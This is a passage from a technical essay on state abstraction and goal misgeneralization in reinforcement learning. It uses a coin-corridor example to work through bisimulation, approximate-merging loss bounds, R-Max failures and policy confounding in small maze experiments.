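$$\frac{2\eta+2\gamma(n-1)\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original process. The corridor has $n=4$ with the finished state, and $\eta$ must be 1 to cover its disagreement. With a discount factor of 0.9 the limit comes to 740, although no return in the corridor exceeds 1. The cap would have to be about 0.001 before the formula excluded a loss of 0.9. A guarantee of this kind holds for every choice of weights, so it cannot make use of the fact that the states in disagreement were rare.

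### The corridor with some coins on the left

Now suppose the coin is in cell 1 in a share $p < 0.5$ of the training runs and in cell 5 in the rest. The robot starts in cell 3. If it sees only its own cell, its path cannot depend on where the coin is, so coin-left states make up the same share $p$ of each of its three classes. A move into cell 5 therefore gives an average reward of $1-p$, and a move into cell 1 gives $p$. At $p=0.01$, the robot learns a reward of 0.99 for moving into cell 5 and 0.01 for moving into cell 1, wherever the coin is.

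Such a robot can go right twice to reach cell 5, for an average return of $0.9(1-p)$, or left twice to reach cell 1, for an average return of $0.9p$. Turning back only delays the reward, and choosing the direction at random gives a return between the two. For $p$ below 0.5, always going right is best. A robot that sees the coin gets 0.9 in every run, because the coin is always two moves away. The merge therefore lowers the average return by $0.9-0.9(1-p)=0.9p$.

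| Share of runs with the coin on the left | Intended return of always going right | Loss against a robot that sees the coin | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row can only describe the robot's use after training, since a robot trained with every coin on the left would learn to go left. The proxy return is the same in every row because the robot always enters cell 5 on its second move. The loss in use depends on the share of coins on the left then, not on the share in training.

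The robot's average training return does not reveal the loss. At $p=0.01$ the learned rewards predict a return of $0.9\times 0.99=0.891$, which is what the robot gets. Chaudhari, Deshpande and colleagues proved in *Abstract Reward Processes* that, for any merge, rewards and transitions averaged over a policy's own visits give exactly that policy's expected return. Their proof covers runs of limited length without discounting, but the corridor's figures also match with a discount. The result applies only to the policy that supplied the visits, in the environment where it made them. If every coin is on the left, the prediction is still 0.891 but the return is 0.

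A separate line of work finds a similar loss without merging any states. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment as a collection of levels, with a true goal and a proxy goal as two reward functions on the same states. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing to a degree $C$ if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than $C$. The paper's running example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so the proxy is "go to the corner". In the corridor, the level with the coin on the right is non-distinguishing, and the level with the coin on the left is distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.9.

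They then let the share of distinguishing levels rise from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in use, and suppose that training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. They prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then in use one such policy is optimal for the proxy but falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. This holds because returns lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that fails completely on a share $\alpha$ of levels loses at most $\alpha$ in training. In the corridor, always going right loses $0.9p$, so at $p=0.01$ a tolerance of 0.009 is enough to admit it.

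The policies in this theorem can depend on the level, so a better policy is available, and the theorem shows only that approximate training may not reach it. A robot that merges the coin positions has no better policy available, so it goes right even if training finds the exact optimum among its possible policies. The two accounts therefore differ when distinguishing levels are common. At $p=0.4$, a robot that sees the coin loses 0.36 by ignoring it, and any reasonably thorough training would correct that, but a robot with a fixed merge would still go right.

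An experiment by Langosco and colleagues is evidence against a merge that stays fixed throughout training. In their coin game, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents go for it far more often in the test levels. If the merge were permanent, this change would have had no effect. Either the agents had represented the coin's position all along, or a small loss was enough to make them start. The class average therefore describes what an agent can learn while the merge lasts, but not how long it lasts.

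### A harmless merge with the same number of classes

Bisimulation under the intended reward merges none of the six live states. But merging mirror-image states, with the actions relabelled as "towards the coin" and "away from the coin", reduces the six to three classes and loses nothing. Dropping the coin's position also leaves three classes.

| Distance to the coin | States in the class | Value of moving towards it | Value of moving away |
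|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,5), (2,1) | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | (3,5), (3,1) | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | (2,5), (4,1) | 0.81 | 0 |

Both states of each class have these optimal values under the intended reward. Moving towards the coin from distance 1 gives a reward of 1 in either state, so the class average is 1 for every choice of weights. The best policy is to move towards the coin, and its return from cell 3 is 0.9 at every $p$. The robot could train with the coin only in cell 5 and still find it in cell 1.

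*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) writes such a relabelling as a separate map for each state, from the action chosen for the class to the action performed in that state. The map for (3,5) turns "towards" into right, and the map for (3,1) turns it into left. Without these maps, the same three classes are harmful. The robot would have to move in the same direction from (3,5) and (3,1), and the class containing (4,5) and (2,1) would have a disagreement of 1 instead of 0, because moving right gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. When a merge relabels actions, one must therefore compare rewards after the relabelling.

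An abstraction with many classes can also lose reward. Suppose the robot merges only (3,5) with (3,1) and keeps the other four live states separate. The disagreement is zero in all five classes, because no move from cell 3 earns a reward. But a robot with a fixed choice at cell 3 misses the coins on one side. If it goes right when the coin is on the left, it can see in cell 4 that the coin is behind it, but turning back takes it into the merged class, where it goes right again. With a share $p$ of coins on the left, it loses $0.9p$, as much as a robot that never sees the coin.

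Merging states with the same rewards can therefore still cause trouble if those states lead to different classes, which is why bisimulation also places a condition on transitions. In the three-class merge that drops the coin, the trouble also appears first at cell 3. The rewards disagree only at cells 2 and 4, one move from an end, but the robot commits to a direction before it gets there. All three states with the coin on the left are distinguishing states, because moving left is best under the intended reward and moving right is best under the proxy reward. A search for distinguishing states that compared immediate rewards would miss (3,1), where every coin-left run begins.

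### Whether a reward function can be an agent's goal

All of this treats a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, but an agent's goal may be a different type of object. The states belong to the training environment, whereas an agent that plans may have an internal model of a wider world, and its goal may concern parts of that world that no state records. For example, a robot's internal model might include what happens to the coin after the run, and its goal might be that the coin ends up in a bank. No reward on the six states expresses this goal, because the run ends before anything relevant to the goal happens.

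Training provides rewards only in states the agent has visited, and infinitely many functions match those rewards but differ in other states. The claim that the agent pursues one of these functions in (4,1) therefore goes beyond the training record.

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* makes a stronger version of the objection. The framework concerns training that produces a program which itself searches for good outcomes. It distinguishes the objective used in training (the base objective) from the objective the program pursues (the mesa-objective). The post claims that the two always differ in type, so a mesa-objective cannot agree with a base objective at all. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent's inner goal agrees with the intended reward on the training states, and a definition of a proxy goal that relies on such agreement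 fails.

The merging model has an answer because its comparison does not involve the inner goal. The intended reward and the class average are both functions of the environment's states and actions, so they can agree or disagree. One can calculate the average from the classes, the visits and the intended reward without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. The model does require that the agent receives nothing about the environment except the class. The agent's behaviour then depends on the class alone, whatever type of goal it has, so the robot with the goal about the bank would also make the same choice in (3,5) and (3,1). Langosco and colleagues similarly require only that the agent appears to optimise a different reward.

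The model also specifies that a state that never occurred in training gets the average reward of its class. A given agent may not extend its rewards this way, but the claim is falsifiable. The model does not determine a reward for a state in a class that the agent never visited, or for an observation so unlike the training states that nobody knows which class the agent would assign it to.

A limitation of this answer is that, if the model describes only behaviour, it cannot distinguish two robots that have the same classes and choose the same moves but have different inner goals. Suppose one robot's goal is to stand in cell 5, and the other's is to leave the building through an exit it believes is to the right. They behave identically in all six states. If someone replaced the right-hand wall with a door, the first would stop in cell 5 and the second would walk out. We could not have predicted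 this difference from the classes or their averages.

Memory causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Suppose a run continued after the robot entered an empty end cell. A robot that remembered finding cell 5 empty could infer, without seeing the coin, that it was in cell 1. Its behaviour would then depend on its history as well as on the current class. The model can be repaired by counting the history as part of the state, so that the abstraction merges histories instead of positions. The class "in cell 4, has not yet visited cell 5" would then be separate from the class "in cell 4, found cell 5 empty", and the formula for the average would apply as before. No such repair works for the goal about the bank, because the states of a run can't include anything that happens after the run.

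## When the merge costs nothing in training

While the coin stays in cell 5, a robot that ignores it earns as much as one that merges mirror-image states, so training return cannot distinguish the two merges. Only ignoring the coin fails when the coin moves. A merge can leave the training return intact, or nearly so, for four reasons, which have different consequences after a shift that leaves rewards and transitions unchanged.

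| Relation between merged states | Loss in training | Loss after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Equal $Q^*$ under the intended reward | none | none |
| Different $Q^*$, but the states of a class that occur in training all have equal $Q^*$ | none | up to everything |
| Different $Q^*$, same best action | none, if the agent finds that action | none, if the agent finds that action |
| Different best actions, but the differing states are rare | small | grows with their frequency |

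### Equal values under the intended reward

A merge is harmless everywhere if the states in each class have equal $Q^*$ under the intended reward. The merge does not have to be a bisimulation. Under the proxy reward, for example, merging all states that differ only in the coin's position gives a bisimulation. Merging only (3,5) with (3,1) does not, because moving right from those two states leads to different classes. The two states still have equal $Q^*$ under the proxy reward, so the merge does not harm a robot that pursues the proxy.

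*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives a short proof that merging states with equal $Q^*$ for every action preserves their optimal values. Let $q(c,a)$ be the optimal value of action $a$ in class $c$ of the merged process, which averages rewards and transitions over each class with any weights. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between $q(\phi(s),a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The values of the next states are then wrong by at most $\delta$, and discounting shrinks that error to $\gamma\delta$. So $q(c,a)$ lies within $\gamma\delta$ of the weighted average of $Q^*(s,a)$ over the class. When the merged states have equal $Q^*$, that average equals $Q^*(s,a)$ for each state in the class, so $\delta\le\gamma\delta$. Since $\gamma<1$, $\delta=0$.

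The training distribution affects the result only through the weights, and this argument does not depend on them. The result therefore holds however often each state occurs, provided the agent has visited every class.

Such a merge can help an agent in places it has never been. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) describes an agent that looks for a goal on an infinite grid. After each step it learns only whether it moved closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). To find the goal in near-optimal time, it only has to sort its past observations and actions into eight movement directions. The same eight classes work in training, where runs start within three steps of the goal, and in testing, where they start farther away.

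### States that training never produces

Now suppose that some merged states have different $Q^*$, but that within each class, the states that occur in training have the same $Q^*$. If the agent tries every action in every state it visits, the successors of those states also occur in training, so every average in the merged process involves only visited states. Hutter's argument, with $\delta$ measured over these states, again gives $\delta=0$. The agent therefore learns to act optimally in every state that training can produce.

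The corridor with the coin always in cell 5 meets this condition, since only one state of each class occurs.

Whether training could correct such a merge depends on why a state has zero weight. If the environment never puts the coin on the left, more exploration wouldn't help, and no training reward could correct the merge. If the final policy merely avoids a state, the agent can still reach it and probably did before its policy settled.

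For example, suppose the coin is on either side equally often, and the robot merges only (4,5) with (4,1). A robot that walks straight to the coin passes through (4,5) when the coin is on the right. It never enters (4,1), because it turns left at cell 3 when the coin is on the left. It earns 0.9 in every run, so the merge does not reduce this policy's reward.

Suppose the robot instead learns from a period of random moves, which take it to cell 4 equally often with the coin on either side. For the merged class, moving right then has an average value of 0.5. Moving left has a value of about 0.68, because half of the data come from runs in which left leads back towards the coin. The robot therefore learns to go left from cell 4. When the coin is in cell 5, the robot moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 and never collects it. The merge loses no reward only under a policy that avoids (4,1),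 and the data needed to detect the problem were available in training.

### A shared best action

Merging states that share only a best action, such as cells 2, 3 and 4 when the coin is in cell 5, still permits the optimal policy. This is true however often each state occurs, unlike an agreement that holds only when some states never occur.

The difficulty is that the agent may not find the shared action. In the earlier example of the rich and the poor room, merging the rooms led the planner to choose wrongly at the fork before them. Hutter gives a case in which the wrong choice occurs inside the merged class itself. There are two states and two actions, with these rewards:

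| | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| State 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Action α always leads to state 0, and β leads to either state with equal probability. The discount factor is 0, so only the next reward counts, and α is best in both states. If we merge the states, we can judge each action by the average reward it earns when the agent always takes it. An agent that always takes α stays in state 0 and averages 1/6. An agent that always takes β spends half its time in each state and averages 1/4, so β is the better action in the merged process. Hutter notes that the example works for every discount factor below 2/5 and that other examples cover the remaining range.

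The reversal occurs because the two actions' averages weight the states differently. If both averages used the same weights, α would do better, since it does better in each state. So whether this merge does harm depends on how the agent gathers and compares its data.

Planning finds the optimal policy if the merged states also have the same best value. Hutter proves that if the best values agree only to within $\varepsilon$, the merged values are off by at most $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. He leaves open whether the resulting policy must be close to optimal.

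### Differences that are rare

Merged states may also need different actions but seldom occur. Let $B$ be a set of states, and suppose a policy acts optimally everywhere outside $B$. Until a run first enters $B$, this policy and an optimal one do exactly the same things, so the loss can only begin at that step. If the run enters $B$ at step $T$, the loss from then on is at most $V_{\max}$, the largest total available, discounted by $\gamma^T$. This gives

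$$\text{loss}\le \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]\,V_{\max}$$

where a run that never enters $B$ counts as zero. In the corridor, a share $p$ of the runs start with the coin on the left, and the largest total in those runs is 0.9. The limit is $0.9p$, which is exactly what the robot loses. Mustakim and Lehnert prove a related bound for an agent that has learned to act well in the histories it has observed, and its size depends mainly on how often the agent meets histories it has not.

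The argument assumes that the merge does not affect the policy outside $B$. Rare states have little weight in a class average, so they usually don't change which action looks best, but they can if two actions are nearly tied.

A small average loss can also come from a few complete failures. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a run can lose up to 100, the largest possible total. If one run in 1,000 loses that much and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 0.1. If a shift makes such failures more common, the average loss rises in proportion.

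### Bounds for approximate merging

In practice merged states may have similar values without having equal ones. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* gives limits on the resulting loss for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that $Q^*$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between merged states, for every action. Let $\pi_\phi$ be the best policy for the merged process. Then, in every state $s$ of the original process,

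$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from $s$, and $V^{\pi_\phi}(s)$ is the value of following $\pi_\phi$.

The constants come from Hutter's argument. The average of $Q^*$ over a class is now within $\varepsilon$ of each state's value, so $\delta\le\gamma\delta+\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the merged process, the value of the selected action may be too high by that amount and the value of the best action too low by the same amount, so one choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may lose this much at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

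The paper's bound for approximate bisimulation is larger. If merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in reward and in their probability of reaching each class, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon+2\gamma\varepsilon(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of original states. Small differences in the probabilities can add up over many destinations, each worth up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof works out how far apart the $Q^*$ of merged states can then be and inserts the result into the first bound.

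Neither bound is informative once it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, since no policy can lose more than that. For a process with seven states, like the corridor, the bounds have the following values:

| | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total | 10 | 100 |
| Similar $Q^*$: largest loss | $200\,\varepsilon$ | $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$ |
| Similar $Q^*$: uninformative from $\varepsilon=$ | 0.05 | 0.005 |
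| Similar rewards and transitions: largest loss | $12{,}800\,\varepsilon$ | $13{,}880{,}000\,\varepsilon$ |
| Similar rewards and transitions: uninformative from $\varepsilon=$ | 0.00078 | 0.0000072 |

To guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent of the largest total, the first bound requires $\varepsilon=0.0005$ at a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.00005$ at 0.99. Values can be as large as 100 at a discount of 0.99, so the values of merged states must agree to one part in two million. Starre and colleagues quote a version of the second bound that counts classes instead of states and has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the corridor's four classes, this version gives $740\,\varepsilon$ at a discount of 0.9 and $79{,}400\,\varepsilon$ at 0.99.

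The paper adds two bounds for merges that compare the relative sizes of the $Q^*$ values instead of the values themselves. One divides each value by the sum over all actions, and its bound is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\left(\frac{|A|}{1-\gamma}+k\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and the sums for merged states differ by at most $k\varepsilon$. The other uses $e^{Q^*}$ in place of $Q^*$, and its bound has an extra $\varepsilon k$ inside the large brackets. This last result deserves caution. The proof replaces $e^x$ by $1+x$, which is a poor approximation for values as large as 10, and the final formula omits the error terms.

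The paper's experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, for which the first bound is $800\,\varepsilon$ and the largest possible discounted total reward is 20. In Taxi, a grid world with 626 states in which the agent delivers passengers, a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value. At 0.02 the bound allows a loss of 16 out of 20, so it was far too pessimistic. Above 0.025 the value dropped sharply. The paper's explanation is that in a task with a goal, an agent that lacks a critical piece of information cannot reach the goal and gets no reward. In a random process with 100 states and many near-optimal policies, the loss grew smoothly with the tolerance.

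### Why a worst-case bound exposes the proxy merge

The value of moving right is 1 in (4,5) and 0 in (4,1), so a merge that drops the coin's position has $\varepsilon=1$. At a discount of 0.9, the first bound is 200, twenty times the largest possible total. A designer who computes $\varepsilon$ over all states therefore gets no assurance about this merge, however well the robot did in training.

Computing $\varepsilon$ only over the states that occurred gives 0, and so does weighting the disagreement by visits, as with the average reward error earlier. Only the maximum over all states counts the disagreement at (4,1) in full. Bounds weighted by visits, like those of Mustakim and Lehnert, are tighter for the distribution they describe because large errors in states that seldom occur add little to them.

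The worst-case calculation requires the intended $Q^*$ of states that training never produced, so the designers must get it from a model of the environment or from their own judgement. It can also give a large bound for a harmless merge. With the coin always in cell 5, merging (2,5) with (4,5) loses no reward, because moving right is the best move in both. But $Q^*$ for moving left is 0 in one and 0.81 in the other, which gives a bound of 162. A large bound is a reason to examine a merge but doesn't prove that the merge is harmful.

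### Harmless merges that break the Markov property

Bisimulation guarantees that the current class is enough to predict the next one, so the merged process is Markov. Hutter shows that a merge can be harmless without this property, so using it as a test would rule out some harmless merges.

Hutter's example has four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and merges those with the same second digit. From 00, the next observation is equally likely to end in 0 or 1. From 10, it always ends in 1. The probability of staying in the class therefore depends on the first digit, which the agent doesn't see. Hutter chooses the rewards so that the values match anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observation ending in 1 is worth about 5.26. The observation 10 gives no reward, so it is worth $0.9\times5.26$, or about 4.74. The observation 00 gives a reward of about 0.24, and the next observation is worth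 4.5 on average after discounting, so 00 is also worth about 4.74.

The bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ holds in such cases too. Hutter assumes nothing about the environment except that merged histories have similar $Q^*$. This permits what he calls extreme aggregation, which rounds the $Q^*$ value of each action to a grid and merges all histories with the same rounded values. For a tolerated loss $\varepsilon'$, the number of classes is at most

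$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

for any environment whatsoever. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1, a tenth of the largest total, that is 9 million classes. At 0.99, a tolerated loss of a tenth requires up to 90 billion. These numbers are large, but they don't depend on the size of the environment.

Hutter asks whether this result is useful, since anyone who knew $Q^*$ could already read the best policy from it. He answers that an algorithm searching for a good merge need not require the merged process to be Markov. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) extends the approach to merging states and actions together, and drops the requirement that the policy be uniform within a class.

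In the corridor, the test fails in the opposite way. The coin is always in cell 5 during training, so the robot's cell is enough to predict the next cell and the reward perfectly. The merge that drops the coin's position therefore passes the test on training data, even though it is wrong about half of the states.

### A good merge that defeats a learner

A merge can also permit excellent behaviour that the agent never learns. Abel proves this for R-Max, an algorithm that explores by assuming the highest possible reward for any action it has tried fewer than a set number of times in a state. Without merging, R-Max is guaranteed, with high probability, to act far from optimally on at most a polynomial number of steps.

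Abel's counterexample is a chain of three states with the actions left, right and loop. Looping in the last state, $s_2$, gives the highest reward. Looping in $s_0$ or $s_1$ gives a tiny reward of 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.95, Abel gives these approximate optimal values, on a scale where staying in $s_2$ is worth 1:

| State | Left | Right | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
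| $s_1$ | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| $s_2$ | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The values of $s_0$ and $s_1$ differ by at most 0.05, within Abel's tolerance of 0.1, so the agent may merge them. Moving right is the best action in both states, so the agent can still follow the optimal policy after the merge. A planner that weights the two states equally would also find this policy. In its model, moving right reaches $s_2$ half the time and is worth about 0.90, compared with about 0.86 for left or loop.

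R-Max starts in $s_0$ and, while its estimates are tied, tries the actions in the fixed order left, right, loop. Left keeps it in $s_0$, right takes it to $s_1$, loop keeps it in $s_1$, and the next left returns it to $s_0$. It therefore never tries right from $s_1$. Once it has tried each action often enough, its model contains no route from the merged class to $s_2$, so it loops forever for a tiny reward. Every further step is a mistake, so the number of mistakes has no limit. In a test of 250 steps, averaged over 50 runs, R-Max with merging remained far from optimal.

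The failure comes from how the samples were collected. All samples of moving right came from $s_0$, so $s_0$ had all the weight for that action, while the samples of looping came from $s_1$. Abel concludes that merging states while interacting with the environment is different from learning in a merged process whose weights are fixed beforehand. Unlike in the corridor, anyone who knows the reward at $s_2$ can see the failure in the training return, though the agent never observes that reward.

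Later results give conditions under which optimistic learning works. Starre and colleagues show that merging can make successive samples depend on one another, which invalidates the usual proofs for algorithms like R-Max. They replace the statistical inequality in those proofs with one that allows this dependence, and prove a guarantee for merged states with similar rewards and transitions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) reports that running an optimistic algorithm unchanged on merged states makes it perform worse by an amount that depends on the merging error, which the agent doesn't need to know. It credits Dong and colleagues with showing this earlier for an optimistic form of Q-learning. Abel's chain does not contradict the R-Max guarantee, because $s_0$ and $s_1$ have similar values but very different transitions. Moving right reaches $s_2$ with probability 1 from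 $s_1$ and 0 from $s_0$.

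## How a settled policy makes a distinction look unnecessary

Every merge discussed so far was in place before learning began. A neural network learns its merges during training, and it can also lose a distinction it learned earlier. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe one cause of this loss, policy confounding, which arises from the agent's own behaviour. As the policy settles, it creates a correlation between two variables, and the agent begins to use one in place of the other.

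### How one variable comes to stand in for another

Their main example is a maze called Frozen T-Maze. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, which identifies the one of two goals at the far end that gives a reward of 1. The other goal gives −1, and each step costs 0.1. After the first cell the agent sees only its location, but its input includes recent observations, so it can still look up the signal. The loss happens in stages:

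1. Early in training the agent tries many routes. It reaches the same cells after either signal, so it needs the signal to tell which goal pays.
2. The policy converges. The agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the matching goal.
3. The training data narrow to these two routes, which do not overlap after the first cell.
4. Each later cell now occurs with only one signal, so the location alone predicts the rewards and the best moves.
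5. The network stops using the signal everywhere except at the start.

The corridor has the same structure if the coin lies on either side equally often and the robot walks straight to it. After the robot leaves cell 3, its cell shows where the coin is, so merging (4,5) with (4,1) did not hurt such a robot's performance in the earlier example.

In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, the designers placed the coin at the right-hand end, so the correlation existed before the agent did anything. With policy confounding, the agent helps produce the correlation, so it can still reach the states that would show the merge is wrong.

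### Representations that are Markov for one policy

Suau and colleagues describe a state as a list of variables, such as the robot's cell and the coin's cell, and a representation as a choice of which variables to keep. The choice can differ from state to state. A representation is Markov if it meets the two conditions for bisimulation, that merged states have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each class. It is minimal if dropping any other variable would break one of those conditions. In the T-maze, the minimal representation keeps the signal and the location. In the corridor under the intended reward, it keeps both cells.

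A representation is $\pi$-Markov, or policy-Markov, if the same conditions hold among the states that a particular policy $\pi$ visits, for the actions that $\pi$ takes there. For example, a policy that never leaves the starting state needs no variables, because the agent always stays in place and gets the same reward. Suau and colleagues prove that a $\pi$-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one, and sometimes needs fewer.

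Confounding is defined by comparing two ways of arriving in a class. If the robot walks to cell 4 under its settled policy, moving right gives a reward of 1. If someone places the robot in cell 4 without regard to where the coin is, the same move gives 1 or 0. A policy confounds a representation if, for some class and action, the reward or the probabilities of the next class differ between the two cases.

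They prove that $\pi$ confounds any $\pi$-Markov representation that uses, in at least one state, only some of the variables that a minimal Markov representation uses. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the rewards and transitions of each class would be the same for all its states, including those the policy never visits, so the smaller representation would be Markov in the full sense. But no representation smaller than a minimal one is Markov.

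The theorem concerns which representations fit a policy's experience, and a learner may still keep the larger representation. The definition also does not account for why a state went unvisited. If the coin always lies in cell 5, a merge that drops its position counts as confounded by the policy, although no policy could have reached a state with the coin on the left.

A settled policy can also lead an agent to rely on variables that have nothing to do with the task. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent sees its location and a clock. If every run starts in the same cell and the agent always makes the same moves, the time determines the location, so the agent can choose its moves by the clock alone. They cite earlier work by Song and colleagues in which agents relied on a game's timer or on background clouds.

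### Three mazes

Suau and colleagues test the idea in three small mazes. They train an agent in the original version of each maze, then evaluate it in a version that forces it off its usual path and into situations it could have reached during training.

| Maze | What a settled agent can ignore | Change at evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | the signal, after the first cell | ice pushes the agent from one route to the other |
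| Key2Door (collect a key, then open a door) | whether it has collected the key | the agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion (walk along the top row to a goal) | which row it is in | a sign forces it into the bottom row |

The paper compares two learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from moves its current policy has just made. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates action values from a replay buffer, a store of past moves made by many earlier policies. If narrow data cause the problem, it should be worse with PPO.

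Averaged over 10 random seeds, PPO's return in the changed version of all three mazes rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one route, while its return in the original version stayed high. DQN performed optimally in both versions long after its policy had converged. The rise and later fall in PPO's return shows that the agents had learned behaviour that worked off the usual path and then lost it.

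Suau and colleagues tested whether the network had stopped using the signal by switching only the signal in the T-maze policy's observations and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's effect at the start of the maze had grown. This test measures only the policy's output, so the network might still have carried the signal internally.

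Further experiments varied how narrow the data were. DQN's performance in the changed mazes also declined when its buffer held only the latest 10,000 experiences instead of the usual 100,000. The share of moves DQN made at random fell from 100% to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. The small buffer therefore held no random moves after about step 30,000, while the large one kept some until about step 120,000. By this reasoning, the large buffer would also stop protecting DQN's performance in a long enough run.

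In the T-maze, a final exploration rate of 0.1 let DQN cope with the changed maze even with the small buffer. PPO has no exploration rate to set, so Suau and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones, and its performance in the changed maze no longer declined. Both measures also helped in Diversion, but neither was enough in Key2Door.

Figures in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest why a settled policy can make it look unnecessary to record whether the agent has the key. In its version of Key2Door, the agent starts beside the key and moves left or right along the corridor. An agent that moves at random already has the key on 83 per cent of its visits to the location next to the door. An agent that takes the best action 90 per cent of the time almost never arrives there without it. With two actions, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of moving at random still takes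 the best action 90 per cent of the time, so that much noise produces hardly any visits without the key.

Suau and colleagues demonstrate the effect in simple mazes built to expose it. They do not establish how widely it occurs in realistic settings, although they cite earlier reports of particular forms of it in larger environments. They also consider their remedies partial. A lookup table has a separate entry for each state, so it merges none of them, and its entry for (4,1) stays unchanged after the policy stops going there.

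### How the learning rule treats common and rare states

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms that raise or lower the probability of each action they try, in proportion to a score. One possible score is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected total after the action. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the class:

$$A(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(\phi(s))$$

Suau shows that the choice affects whether the agent keeps a distinction. Suppose the agent's representation in Key2Door keeps only its location. At the location next to the door, a move to the right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages depend on the policy:

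| Chance of taking the best action | Share of visits without the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.069 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the algorithm uses $Q^{\pi}$, every visit with the key pushes the agent to go right at full strength, even after the policy has settled. A visit without the key has a score of 0, so it doesn't discourage going right. If the algorithm uses advantages, the push from the common visits with the key fades as the policy settles, and a rare visit without the key produces a large push in the other direction.

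Suau proves that the advantage always contains this correction. The advantage equals $1-P$ times the gap between an action's value and the average value of the alternatives in its class, where $P$ is the probability of that state and action within the class. If the algorithm could average exactly over all its experience, the choice of score would make no difference, because subtracting a value that does not depend on the action leaves that average unchanged. But the algorithm learns from small batches, which may contain only one of the merged states.

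In his experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both versions of all three mazes, while those trained on $Q^{\pi}$ did poorly in the changed versions. In the T-maze, the agents trained on $Q^{\pi}$ settled on one route for each signal and largely ignored the signal after the start. Those trained on advantages kept varying their routes and responded to the signal throughout the maze.

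PPO failed in the earlier study even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suspects that a common step, rescaling the advantages within each batch, removes the correction. PPO failed in the changed Key2Door maze with this step and did well without it. Larger batches helped the agents trained on $Q^{\pi}$ in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-maze.

These results come from the same three mazes, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones. His theorem also assumes that the algorithm estimates $Q^{\pi}$ for the full state from actual runs. Still, the results show that a settled policy doesn't lead to a merge on its own. It makes the merge compatible with the data, and the learning algorithm affects whether the network adopts it.

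### The price of noting the coin's side

A network might drop a distinction simply because keeping it uses limited resources. One can model this by charging the agent a price $\lambda$, in units of reward, for each bit of information it uses. Suppose the coin lies on the left in a share $p$ of the runs. The average number of bits needed to record its side is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

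which is 1 bit when both sides are equally likely and close to 0 when one side is nearly certain. As calculated earlier, a robot that sees the coin earns $0.9p$ more per run than one that always goes right. If the robot must either keep the distinction in full or drop it, dropping wins when

$$\lambda>\frac{0.9p}{H(p)}$$

At $p=0.01$, noting the side costs 0.081 bits and earns 0.009, so dropping wins once a bit costs more than about 0.11.

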